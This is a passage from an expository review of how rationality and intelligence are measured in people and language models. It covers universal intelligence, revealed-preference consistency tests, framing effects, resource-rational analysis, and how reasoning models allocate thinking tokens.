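Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. The weighting therefore tends to favor agents that expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

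One drawback is that simple environments dominate the score. Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, would score lower than a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because the basic program learns a little in almost every environment. That seems fair to a machine that could only play chess, but a hospital ward also takes a very long program to describe. If that program is 1,000 bits longer than one for a coin-guessing game, the ward gets about $10^{301}$ times less weight, and a doctor's skill there hardly affects her score.

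Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter proposed estimating it by testing agents on a sample of environments and replacing $K$ with a measure that a computer can calculate. They didn't know how people would do, but thought people might not score very highly compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses.

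The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs it. Similarly, a task that takes one line in one programming language may take ten in another. If a different reference machine swaps the program lengths in the two-environment example, the first agent's contribution falls to 0.025 and the second's rises to about 0.131, which reverses their ranking.

Legg and Hutter expected the choice of reference machine to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the difference can be if it isn't. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the test. An environment can be designed so that AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads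 to the maximum reward. If the test uses a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. With a suitable machine, even an agent that does nothing can come as close as we like to the top score.

Leike and Hutter called the score "entirely subjective". They also described the reference machines in their proofs as unnatural, so a defender of the score can argue for using a natural one. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring that it can imitate some standard machine with a short program still leaves the problem of choosing the standard machine.

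Universal intelligence is better understood as a measure of capability than of rationality. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out the resources an agent uses, arguing that a smaller brain would not make a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human. They would give a high score to an agent that looked up every action in an impossibly large table. The score rewards agents that learn quickly from what they observe, so it partly measures how well they use information, but not how well they use computing power.

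Another of Leike and Hutter's results separates the two ideas more clearly. They built a version of AIXI that starts out almost certain that it will get no reward ever again if it departs from a particular routine. As long as the routine brings reasonable reward, the agent never tries anything else, so it never finds out that it was wrong. If the routine is to predict a sequence of zeros and ones by a method that gets a third of them right, the agent does worse than someone tossing a coin. Yet it always picks the act with the highest expected utility given its beliefs, so we can call it irrational only by criticising the beliefs it started with.

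Legg and Hutter regarded efficiency as a separate and important goal, which they described as getting the most intelligence per unit of computation. This ratio can mislead. An agent that scores 0.1 with one unit of computation has a higher ratio than an agent that scores 0.6 with ten, although it achieves very little. Comparing what agents achieve when given the same amount of computation avoids this problem.

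None of the scores in the table below includes such a budget. Anyone who wants to judge how well a person and a machine use their computing power has to add one, or compare each agent with the best program its own hardware could run.

| Score | Same utility for all agents? | Same information? | Same computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marwala's measure | Yes, but the result depends on where zero is | No, better data raises accuracy | No |
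| Bits | Only the ranking of outcomes matters | No | No |
| Baseline-relative score | Not required, because units and zero points cancel | Only if the best option is best on the agent's own evidence | No |
| Regret | Yes, or at least a common unit | Only if the best option is best on the agent's own evidence | No |
| Gap from a certified bound | Yes, set by the problem | Yes, if every agent gets the full problem | No |
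| Engine score in chess | Yes, set by the engine | Yes, both see the board | No, the engine calculates far more |
| Universal intelligence | Yes, set by each environment's rewards | Partly, since agents bring different prior knowledge | No |

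## Testing people and language models for consistent choice

Most of the scores in the last section require someone to choose a utility function and to know, or estimate, the highest utility an agent could have achieved. Economists have a test that requires neither. They record a series of choices and check whether any utility function could account for all of them. A person and a machine can both take this test even if their preferences are very different.

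### Budget tasks

In a budget task, you choose how to spend a sum of money on two or more goods at given prices, then choose again after the prices change. The volunteers in *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality*, for instance, chose combinations of milk and cookies from 11 budgets.

Lena has €10 to spend on fruit each day. On Monday apples cost €1 and pears €2, and she buys five pears. On Tuesday apples cost €2 and pears €1, and she buys five apples. On Monday she could have bought five apples for €5 and spent the rest on more fruit, but she chose the pears, so she seems to prefer five pears to five apples. On Tuesday she could have bought five pears for €5, but she chose the apples, so she seems to have the opposite preference. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits both choices.

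Marco, with the same budget, buys six apples and two pears on Monday, and two apples and six pears on Tuesday. On each day, the other day's fruit would have cost €14, more than he could afford. He never turned down one bundle for the other, so his choices don't conflict.

The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Buying the bundle $x_t$ at prices $p_t$ reveals a preference for it over any other bundle $x_s$ that the agent could have afforded, that is, whenever

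$$p_t \cdot x_s \leq p_t \cdot x_t$$

As *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains, choices violate GARP when these preferences form a circle and at least one of the rejected bundles cost less than the bundle the agent bought instead. Lena's circle has two steps, but longer circles also count.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this rule captures everything the choices can tell us. If they satisfy GARP, some utility function that increases with the amount of each good explains all of them, and if they violate it, none does. His proof uses a set of inequalities, one for each ordered pair of choices:

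$$u_s - u_t \leq \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of the bundle bought on day $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is a positive number, roughly the utility of one more euro that day. The choices pass if we can find numbers that satisfy every inequality. For Lena, Monday's prices require Tuesday's apples to be worth at least $5\lambda_1$ less than Monday's pears, and Tuesday's prices require the pears to be worth at least $5\lambda_2$ less than the apples, so no numbers satisfy both. For Marco, each bundle may be worth up to $4\lambda$ more than the other, so we can give them the same utility.

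### The efficiency index

GARP treats a slip of a few cents like a complete reversal. To measure how serious a violation is, economists often use Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. They count a bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the agent spent:

$$p_t \cdot x_s \leq e \, p_t \cdot x_t$$

Lowering $e$ removes comparisons until those left no longer form a circle. The index is the highest $e$ at which the choices satisfy GARP, or the limit of such values if there is no highest one. Each of Lena's bundles cost half her budget on the other day, so her index is 0.5. If she had bought two apples and four pears on Monday and four apples and two pears on Tuesday, each bundle would have cost €8 on the other day, and her index would be 0.8. An agent with no violations scores 1.

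The index is roughly the share of the budget that the agent didn't waste, although economists dispute this reading. The index can also miss a violation. Suppose Lena has €12 and buys six pears on Monday, when four apples and four pears would have cost exactly €12. On Tuesday she buys the four apples and four pears, when six pears would have cost €6. Her choices violate GARP, but the slightest reduction in $e$ removes Monday's comparison, so her index is 1. Andrews (2026) proves in *Revealed Rationality* that such exact ties in cost almost never happen if researchers draw the prices at random.

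He also describes an alternative that measures how much money a trader could extract from the agent. In the original example, a trader could buy each of Lena's bundles for €5 on the day it was cheap and sell it to her for €10 on the day she wanted it. The trader would keep €10 of the €20 she spent.

The index means little unless we know how easily an agent could have passed by luck. Suppose someone picks a point at random on each day's budget line. He contradicts himself only if he could have afforded Monday's bundle on Tuesday and Tuesday's bundle on Monday. Each has a one-in-three chance, so he passes eight times out of nine. Someone choosing at random is much less likely to pass a test with more tasks and varied prices.

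### GPT-3.5 and 347 people

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave budget tasks to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods: two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. For each pair of goods, the researchers ran a set of 25 tasks 100 times. They also gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative American sample.

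When the researchers simulated random choosers, 99.9% of them violated GARP, so the test was hard to pass by luck. GPT-3.5 passed it in 95 of the 100 runs on risk, 89 on time, 81 on sharing and 92 on food. The table gives the average index, including the model's scores on two variants of the tasks.

| | People, original tasks | GPT-3.5, original tasks | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
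|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

On the original tasks, the model was more consistent than people, though people's scores were also close to 1. Its advantage depended on how the researchers presented the choices. The original wording gave prices in the form "1 point buys so many units". When Chen and colleagues changed this to "so many points buy 1 unit", the budgets stayed the same but the model's scores fell sharply. They also fell when the model had to pick from a list of 11 bundles. People's scores also fell, but by less.

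Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 fell back on phrases that are common in its training text, such as "50-50 split". Strictly following such a rule would have earned it a perfect score, because an agent that always spends half its money on each good never violates GARP. Neither does one that always spends everything on meat. GPT-3.5 must therefore have switched between rules or applied one inconsistently.

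Even the model's high scores on the original tasks may come largely from a single rule. Chen and colleagues estimated the utility function that best fitted the choices, and the model's function was almost the same in all four domains. It was close to the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, with equal weight on each. The model gave its own payment a weight of 0.51 and the stranger's 0.49, while people gave their own 0.74. It also weighted meat and tomatoes equally. The model seems to have treated pairs of numbers the same way whatever they stood for. It would not eat the food or receive the money, so it's unclear whether its choices reflected preferences about either.

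Chen and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with earlier studies of people, in which the average index was 0.918. That comparison is weaker because those studies used different tests. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices with three goods. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the average index was 0.870. We can't tell how GPT-3.5 would have done on this test, since more choices give an agent more chances to contradict itself.

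The people who failed that harder test were not choosing at random. Aguiar and Kashaev further trained a forecasting program on simulated shoppers who never violated GARP, which reduced its error in predicting the real people's next five to fifteen choices by 17–18%. So perfectly consistent choice was a useful approximation even for people who mostly fell short of it.

### Consistency in newer models

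Andrews proposes testing language models this way on a large scale. A computer can generate any number of budget tasks, and nobody has to supply correct answers, because a violation shows up in the choices alone. Developers could also penalise violations during training. Andrews doesn't run any of these tests in his paper.

Andrews would also test stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and dry weather also a 60% chance. It should then be willing to pay €0.60 for a ticket worth €1 if it rains, and €0.60 for a ticket worth €1 if it doesn't. It would spend €1.20 and get back €1 whatever the weather. Andrews cites work from 2025 that found many such inconsistencies in models' forecasts, even when the models reasoned at length. It also found that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. That makes sense for probabilities, since forecasts that contradict each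 other can't all be right, but preferences can't be checked for accuracy in this way.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (June 2026), Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several versions of Llama and Qwen. The models chose between two investments by producing a single letter, without reasoning first. One investment might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies) of 10%, and the other an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%.

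All twelve models favoured an investment that had both a higher return and less risk. They also rarely ranked three investments in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. On a scale where 1 means no circles, eleven models scored at least 0.957, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

But the models also responded to things that shouldn't matter. When options A and B were the same investment, nine of the twelve favoured one letter by more than 95 to 5 on average. This is harmless when the options are identical, as Buchanan and Foster point out, but it could decide a choice between two investments that are nearly equally good. To keep this bias out of their other scores, they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, but a customer who asks only once gets an answer with the bias included.

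Adding a third investment worse than both others also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster score this so that 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds between the original two shifted by a factor of three. The models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. They often still ranked the original two in the same order, so the effect would mainly show in close decisions.

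Every model avoided risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's choices by the formula

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in percent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and a higher $\beta$ means more caution. Take a choice between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%. With the $\beta$ of 0.0031 estimated for the smaller Qwen 3 model, the safe investment is worth 5.6 and the risky one 6.9. With Ministral 3's 0.0114, they are worth 4.4 and −1.4. The two models would choose differently, and a consistency test can't tell a saver which of them suits her.

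### Do larger models have more coherent values?

The choices so far involve small amounts of money or food. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between statements about a wide range of outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar report in *Incoherent Values* (2026) that Mazeika's team concluded that the models had stable, transitive preferences that a utility function could represent, and that larger models were more coherent. If that is right, consistency may come with capability, as Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected.

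Ajayi and colleagues reply that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. They tested whether the preferences extended to new cases. If a model prefers a river clean enough for fishing to a new park, it should also prefer a river clean enough for drinking to the park, unless something unusual is going on. The researchers took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They paired every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, and checked whether the model ever chose a better version less often than a worse one.

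They tested three sizes of GPT-5.4, with reasoning off and on. The table shows how often the seven versions came out in the right order, with ties allowed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models. The largest was not the most coherent, which is evidence against a simple link between size and coherence. But the measure is strict, because a whole series fails if a model chooses the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48%. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the versions and GPT-5.5 checked their order, although people reviewed them too, so some failures may be disagreements about which version is better.

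The measure can also be too lenient. The researchers showed each pair equally often in both orders, so a model that always picked the first statement it saw would choose every version exactly half the time and get a perfect score. Ajayi and colleagues have a separate test that would detect this, in which the model directly compares two versions of the same outcome.

### Framing and familiar puzzles

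The best-known test of framing in people comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. A second group chose between the same two programmes, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

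If the two groups were alike, at least half of these people would have changed their answer when the wording changed. No utility function that depends only on who lives and dies can explain that. Either answer would have been consistent if people had kept to it, so Tversky and Kahneman didn't need to decide how cautious a government should be with lives.

Researchers have tested language models on many puzzles of this kind. Andrews reports that a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues found later models departed less from rational choice than earlier ones. But the disease problem and the bat-and-ball question appear in many books and articles, and a model trained on the standard answer can repeat it without being able to solve a new problem with the same structure. Changing the story and the numbers is a better test, and so is Chen and colleagues' reworded price list. Andrews suggests writing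 the underlying problem first, describing it in several ways, and counting any contradiction between the answers against the model.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, add that a language model that seems irrational may be doing well at what its developers trained it to do, which differs from the standard we judge it by. This explains the errors, but it doesn't help someone who relies on the model's advice.

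### Reasoning models and emotional prompts

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether several families of models satisfied the axioms of expected utility. Models that reasoned before answering violated the axioms less often. The researchers then tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks where psychologists had already measured people's behaviour. They didn't test a new group of people, so the comparison with people is less direct than in Chen and colleagues' study.

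Qwen3-4B mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. For example, it would tend to choose a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5, because the gamble is worth $10 on average. It also showed little loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. This doesn't make it more rational than a cautious person, who can be just as consistent.

The model did worse in other respects. It strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance to a bet with unknown odds. Suppose a bag contains only red and black balls, in unknown proportions. Someone who would rather bet on a coin toss than on either colour is acting as if red and black each had less than a 50% chance, though one of them must be drawn. People often do this too, and Andrews notes that some may want a machine to be wary when it doesn't know the odds.

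The model also reversed the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Someone who would sell a mug for €6 but pay only €4 for it may miss some good trades, but an agent that would pay €6 and sell for €4 loses €2 every time a dealer sells it the mug and buys it back.

Emotional prompts changed the model's choices much more than its consistency. When Tak and colleagues told it to act as if it felt even mild fear, it never gambled. When they told it to be angry, it gambled more, even at bad odds. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as an elderly person, a child or a college graduate, among others, and its index hardly changed. But according to Andrews, a 2025 study by Wen found that roles such as "economist" and "biotechnology expert" made models considerably less consistent.

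These results make it hard to tell which choices belong to the same agent. Andrews recommends keeping one role throughout each test, because we have no reason to expect a frightened character and an angry one to agree. But this allowance can go too far, because Lena would also be perfectly consistent if we treated Lena on Monday and Lena on Tuesday as two people in different moods. Someone who uses a model to make decisions for a year needs to know how it behaves across all the prompts she is likely to write.

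### What a high score leaves open

An agent can choose consistently without reasoning. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms choose food as if they were maximising utility. The paper distinguishes this "technical rationality" from psychological rationality, which requires logical reasoning, and notes that an agent can have either without the other.

An agent that chooses consistently may also serve people badly. Suppose a family has a program do its weekly shopping, and the program spends the whole budget on apples every time. It never violates GARP, so its consistency index is 1. The father sometimes buys the more expensive fruit by mistake and has an index of 0.95, but he brings home food the family wants, so he does far better by the family's utility function.

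Buchanan and Foster showed how little consistency constrains an agent's goals. They retrained the small Llama 3.1 model to follow their investment formula with two different values of $\beta$, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and its choices closely matched the formula each time. With the lower $\beta$, the model would take the 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%, which scores 9.9, over the safer investment, which scores 6.0. With the higher $\beta$, the scores are 5.5 and 5.4, so the model would be almost indifferent. An investor close to retirement and one with decades ahead of her would probably want different versions, though both could pass every test of consistency.

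## Testing how people and language models spend their thinking

The tests in the last section record what an agent chooses, but not how much it thinks before choosing. Someone who spends an hour picking a bag of rice can still be perfectly consistent. To judge how well an agent uses its computing power, we have to compare the thinking it did with the thinking that was worth doing.

### Resource-rational analysis

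The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a method for this comparison, called resource-rational analysis. It applies bounded optimality to the mind and counts the cost of thinking. In slightly simplified notation, Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, defines the resource-rational strategy as

$$h^\star = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H_B} \left( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \right)$$

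Here $H_B$ is the set of mental strategies the brain $B$ can carry out, and $u$ is the person's own utility function. The cost is the value of whatever else she could have done with the time and mental effort. Both averages are over the situations she might be in, given what she has observed.

Researchers apply the definition in five steps:

1. They describe the problem that the mind has to solve.
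2. They assume which strategies it could use, what these cost, and how much an accurate answer is worth.
3. They calculate which strategy gives the best trade-off.
4. They compare this strategy with what people do.
5. If the two differ, they revise their assumptions and try again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

Suppose Priya has to choose between two supermarket checkouts. Checkout A has been faster on 70% of similar occasions. She doesn't know this figure, but she can recall individual occasions, each drawn at random from the past. We assume she recalls an odd number of occasions and joins whichever checkout was faster in most of them.

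If she recalls only one, she has a 70% chance of joining A, which is faster 70% of the time, and a 30% chance of joining B, which is faster 30% of the time. Her chance of joining the faster queue is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If she recalls three, at least two will favour A 78.4% of the time, so her chance rises to 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 61.4%. Even with unlimited memories she can't do better than 70%, because A is slower 30% of the time.

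Now suppose each memory takes a second to recall. The table shows how many seconds she saves on average, after subtracting the time spent remembering.

| Memories | Chance of joining the faster queue | Net saving if the faster queue saves 50 seconds | Net saving if it saves 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 28.0 | 115.0 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 27.7 | 119.7 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 26.7 | 122.0 |
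| 9 | 66.0% | 24.0 | 123.1 |

Priya should stop after one memory when 50 seconds are at stake, even though recalling more would make her choice more accurate, but she should recall nine when 200 seconds are at stake. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) used a similar argument in *One and Done?* to explain why people often seem to decide from only one or a few samples.

We can't tell from a group's behaviour how much thinking each member did. If 100 shoppers each recall one occasion, about 70 will join A and 30 will join B. Their choices as a group then match the odds, although no shopper knows them. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei raised this problem with a 2006 study by Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, in which people predicted everyday quantities such as how long someone would live. The predictions looked optimal when averaged over many people, but each person may have drawn on only a small sample.

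### Anchoring as stopping early

Anchoring is people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just thought about, even an irrelevant one. Lieder argues that it can result from people stopping their thinking at the right time, though psychologists have usually treated it as irrational.

Suppose a visitor has to guess how many seats a theatre has. Everything she knows points to 500, but she has just seen the number 420 on a poster and starts from there. Each adjustment halves the remaining gap and takes 15 cents' worth of effort, and each seat of error will cost her 1 cent. The first adjustment takes her to 460 and saves 40 cents. The second takes her to 480 and saves 20 cents. A third would save only 10 cents, so she stops. If she had started at 580, she would have stopped at 520 for the same reason.

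Lieder's model works the same way, except that the adjustments are partly random. With enough adjustments, the estimates would no longer depend on the starting number. The model predicts that anchoring gets stronger when time is more costly and weaker when errors are more costly. In the theatre example, if each seat of error cost 2 cents, the visitor would make a third adjustment and stop at 490. Lieder and his colleagues confirmed both predictions in two experiments.

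These results are good evidence that people adjust their estimates more when accuracy matters more. They don't explain why people started from a number on a poster. The model takes a person's initial state of mind as given, so it can show that she stopped adjusting at a sensible time, but not that her starting point was sensible.

Lieder gives a similar explanation of why people overestimate the frequency of disasters. Someone with time to imagine only a few outcomes should imagine each one in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its utility is from the average. Suppose a trip has a 1% chance of an accident whose utility is 99 units from the average, and a 99% chance of an ordinary day whose utility is 1 unit from it. Both products are 0.99, so she should imagine the accident half the time. She should then correct for having imagined it so often, but with so few outcomes some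 of the bias will remain. In an experiment, people overestimated the frequency of events more when they considered the events more extreme.

### Whether the costs can excuse any mistake

One objection is that researchers can choose how much time to assume thinking takes after seeing the behaviour. Suppose 200 seconds are at stake and Priya recalls only one occasion. On the assumptions above, she should have recalled nine. But a researcher could defend her by assuming that each memory takes four seconds instead of one. One memory would then save 116 − 4 = 112 seconds and three would save only 122.7 − 12 = 110.7, so she would have been right to stop at one. The fifth step of the method seems to encourage this. Russell's remark that enough assumptions can make any mistake look well designed applies here too.

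Lieder's version of the method lets researchers find fault with people's thinking. Once they have made a reasonable attempt to base the assumed limits on evidence, they may stop revising the model, even if behaviour still differs substantially from its prediction. Lieder and his colleagues found fault with how people choose among several gambles after comparing people's choices with strategies from a computer search for good ones.

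In one set of gambles, looking at a payoff cost the equivalent of 1 cent, and no payoff was higher than 25 cents. The best strategy the computer found was to look only at each gamble's payoff in the most likely outcome, and to take the first gamble where that payoff was at least about 16 cents. People often used this strategy where it worked well. But across the sets of gambles, their decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. If the computer missed a better strategy, the true figure is lower.

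That figure still depends on the researchers' assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes. Measuring these separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain answers the objection better.

### Thinking time in online chess

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, used 12.49 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019 to test how people spend their thinking time. The site records the time on each player's clock, so the researchers could measure how long players spent on each of about 519 million moves.

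The researchers estimated the benefit of thinking with a chess engine, Stockfish. They had it pick a move after a very shallow search, which stood in for a player's first impression, and again after a deep search. If the first move gives a 45% chance of winning and the second gives 60%, the benefit is 15 percentage points. If both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero.

In all 11 types of game, players thought longer when the benefit was greater. In games where each player had one minute in total, moves took about 0.67 seconds longer on average when the benefit was 40 points than when it was zero. In ten-minute games, the difference was about 6.7 seconds. Stronger players matched their thinking slightly more closely to the benefit. Within a single game, the correlation between a player's thinking times and the benefits was weak, at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relationship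 and 1 a perfect one.

A player can't know in advance whether thinking will change her mind. Russek and colleagues therefore also estimated how much she could expect to gain from thinking, given how uncertain her first impressions were. This expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players spent longer on uncertain positions even when the deep search would have confirmed their first choice, which is rational if we judge them by the evidence they had. But the estimate assumes that players know how unreliable their first impressions are.

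To measure how much using time to think lowers a player's chance of winning, the researchers counted how often players won from positions of similar strength with different amounts of time left. Suppose players in a certain kind of position win 50% of the time with 100 seconds left and 47% with 80 seconds left. Having 20 fewer seconds then lowers their chance of winning by 3 percentage points. The researchers calculated these differences from game results, so they could not choose them to fit the time players spent on their moves.

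The measurements imply that players should think longer when thinking has a greater benefit, though by less and less as the benefit grows, and when they have more time. Players generally followed this pattern, but they responded less to the time remaining than they should have. With everything else equal, they should have moved faster and faster as their clocks ran down, but they were slowest in the middle of the game. Russek and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because people prepare their opening moves in advance, which the engine doesn't do.

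The study therefore shows that people think longer where it helps more, but not that they think for the best possible amount of time. It also doesn't show that players calculate whether more thinking is worth the time, since a player who just keeps thinking while two moves look equally good might produce a similar pattern.

### One budget for a whole exam

Reasoning models also use more computation when they write more tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven such models could ration their tokens on exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics problems. Each exam had a single token budget. A model saw all the questions and their point values at the start, and could answer them in any order or skip some.

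Suppose a model has 4,000 tokens to answer three questions. The first is worth 3 points and takes 3,000 tokens, the second is worth 9 and takes 1,500, and the third is worth 8 and takes 2,000. If the model works through them in order, it finishes only the first and scores 3, but if it skips the first, it can finish the other two and score 17.

The models mostly worked through the exams in order. The table shows average correlations for exams of each length. When Fan and colleagues measured the effect of position, they controlled for difficulty, and vice versa. To measure the effect of point values, they assigned the points at random.

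| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens spent and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens spent and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The models concentrated more on the early questions as the exams got longer. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a newer model, worked on 23% of the questions in the longest exams. Point values hardly affected how many tokens the models used on a question.

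Working in order is reasonable if the early questions are the best ones to answer. To check this, Fan and colleagues had each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, and used the results to estimate how many points per token it could earn on each question. In one set of 10-question exams, the questions the models worked on overlapped 59% with the best-value questions, which is what random selection would give, and 76% with the earliest questions.

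The models also spent 32% of their tokens on questions they had got wrong when working on them separately. Some of these attempts could have been reasonable on the evidence the model had, since it may have to try a question to find out that it can't solve it. Ignoring the point values is clearer evidence of bad judgement, because the exam stated them openly.

When Fan and colleagues told the models to plan how to use their budget, the five smaller models worked on 54% of the questions in the longest exams instead of 40%. They spread their effort more evenly but still didn't put more of it into the more valuable questions. The researchers also gave each question an equal share of the budget and had the models solve it separately. All seven models did better this way on the longest exams, by 5 percentage points on average, but they did 2.6 points worse on the shortest. Separate questions may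 also be easier because the others can't interfere, so the gain on long exams may not come entirely from dividing the budget better.

Question order affected the scores of the two strongest models most. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points than when the easiest came first. Most of the smaller models lost little or nothing.

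Two features of the study limit what we can infer about language models in general. The instructions stated the total budget but gave no running count of the tokens used, so a model had to estimate how much it had left. Five of the seven models had only 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so larger models might do better.

### Choosing a method for a single problem

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different task. They gave four models 3,000 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to work out from a list of trials which two of several variables determined an outcome.

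Suppose a lamp lights only when two particular switches, out of 16, are both on. There are 120 possible pairs. One method is to check each pair against all the trials. Another is to go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that don't fit. If the lamp lights in a trial with only four switches on, only the 6 pairs among those four remain. If the rule were instead that exactly one of the two switches must be on, the same trial would leave 4 × 12 = 48 pairs, so elimination would help much less.

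The models usually checked pairs one at a time when there were few variables, and used elimination more often as the number grew. They used elimination less on puzzles of the second kind, where it rules out fewer pairs. Another language model classified their methods, and its labels matched those of human judges on 86% of a test sample. As far as Hu and colleagues know, nobody had trained these models to save computation, so they concluded that resource rationality can emerge without any reward for doing so.

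The results show that models can match their method to the problem, but they are weaker evidence that models weigh the computation a method takes against its benefits. The puzzles had no token limit and no penalty for long answers. A model trained only to get answers right might also switch methods, because checking 120 pairs separately gives it more chances to make a mistake. Hu and colleagues mention another possibility, that the models write more on hard puzzles because they have trouble keeping track of intermediate results.

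This finding is compatible with the exam results, because a model can adapt to the problem it is working on without accounting for how much of its budget will be left for the next one. Similarly, Fan and colleagues found that the models spent more thinking on difficult questions when the exam was short, but this effect shrank as more questions shared the budget.

Longer reasoning on a hard problem doesn't guarantee a better answer either. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight models on mathematics and science questions. On average, the models wrote more when the problem was harder. But on easy problems, every model's shorter answers were more accurate than its longer ones. DeepSeek-R1 was right 95% of the time on easy problems when its reasoning was short and 72% when it was long. The models differed on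 hard problems. Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time when its reasoning was long and 22% when it was short, while R1 was right 48% of the time when its reasoning was long and 61% when it was short.

This doesn't show that R1 would have done better if its reasoning had been cut short, since a model may write more because it has already gone wrong. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) cites a study in which models that committed early to a poor approach seldom recovered and lost about 20% of their accuracy. In such cases, the useful decision would be to abandon the approach rather than to think longer or stop.

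### Training models to weigh the cost of thinking

Developers can also put the cost of thinking into the training itself. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a model for each piece of reasoning according to

$$R = \log \frac{P(\text{correct answer with the reasoning})}{P(\text{correct answer without it})} - \gamma \times \text{number of tokens}$$

where $\gamma$ is the price of a token. This has the same form as Lieder's formula, a benefit minus a cost. Suppose each token costs 0.001 and the reasoning takes 500 tokens. If it raises the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 80%, the reward is log 4 − 0.5, or about 0.89. If it raises the chance from 95% to 99%, the reward is about 0.04 − 0.5 = −0.46, so training discourages it. Models trained this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

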